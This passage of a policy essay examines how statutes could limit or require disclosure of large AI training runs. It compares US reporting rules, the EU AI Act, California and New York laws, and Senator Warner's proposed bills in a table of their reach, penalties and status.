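A legislature could forbid training runs above a certain size for everyone, including Google on its own chips. No law in force in the United States or the EU does this. Existing laws and recent proposals mainly require companies to disclose information, but they show what a statute can do that a contract can't.

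In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to report some training runs by foreign customers. As Lu explains, the rule covered large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The reports would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and contact details. The rule wouldn't have limited training or covered American customers such as OpenAI. It relied partly on the 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and no final version is known to have been issued.

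Lu argues that the US Constitution also limits what a reporting law can require. Congress could probably require providers to report objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. Requiring them to judge whether a model is dangerous, or to write software that decrypts customers' data, might violate the First Amendment because it would compel them to speak.

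Laws in the EU, California and New York put duties on developers. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine such developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 1 per cent of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at $2 per chip-hour. New York's law will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

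*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (King & Spalding, 2026) describes the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, part of a package that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published in July 2026. The bill would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. The agency could offer advice but couldn't block the release. The bill defines frontier models by what they can do, with no FLOP threshold. A developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. That is about $90 million a day, so the minimum fine wouldn't deter it much.

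Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would require the operator of any data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to publish the site's electricity and water use each year, whether or not it runs AI. These figures wouldn't reveal a forbidden training run. A 25-megawatt site at full power uses enough electricity in a year for nearly eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and the annual figure would be the same if the site had been used only to answer queries.

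The same bill would override confidentiality clauses that prevented the disclosures it requires. A similar provision for training records would be very useful for enforcing a training limit, because it could let a landlord or cloud provider report what it knew without breaking its contract. Private parties can't override such clauses themselves. A lease between Applied Digital and CoreWeave, for example, can't cancel CoreWeave's promises of secrecy to its customers.

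King & Spalding thought in July that neither bill was likely to pass in its current form before the session ended. Neither is known to have passed by early December, and both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What they must disclose | Penalty | Protects an operator that refuses? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ban | Those who agree to it, and sometimes later landowners | Whatever the contract requires | Suspension, termination or damages | Only as far as the contract allows | Available now |
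| US reporting rule of 2024 | American cloud providers | Some foreign customers' training runs | Civil and criminal | No | Never finalised |
| EU AI Act | Developers that supply models in the EU | Models that reach 10^25 FLOP; serious incidents | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No | In force |
| California's Act | Frontier developers | Safety documents and serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | No | In force |
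| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety documents and serious incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No | From January 2027 |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | Frontier developers | The model itself, to the NSA | At least $100,000 a day | No | Bill |
| Warner's data-centre bill | Data centres of 25 megawatts or more | Electricity, water and backup power | Up to $100,000 a day | Only by overriding confidentiality clauses | Bill |
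| A statutory limit on training | Everyone within its reach | Training records | Fines and orders to stop | Yes, if it says so | Hypothetical |

The fifth column shows the biggest gap in current law. A statutory limit on training could remove an operator's risk of owing damages for cutting off a developer, even if the statute didn't mention operators, because courts generally won't make a company pay for refusing to do something illegal. The limit could also take effect through existing contracts, such as CoreWeave's with OpenAI, which allows suspension when a regulator legally requires it.

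Statutes have some of the same weaknesses as private bans. A FLOP threshold in a statute becomes outdated just as quickly as one in a lease, and developers can move to countries where the statute doesn't apply. The 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months before a new president revoked it with a signature. An Act of Congress is harder to remove because repealing it takes a vote in both chambers, whereas OpenAI and CoreWeave could delete a training cap from a contract in private.
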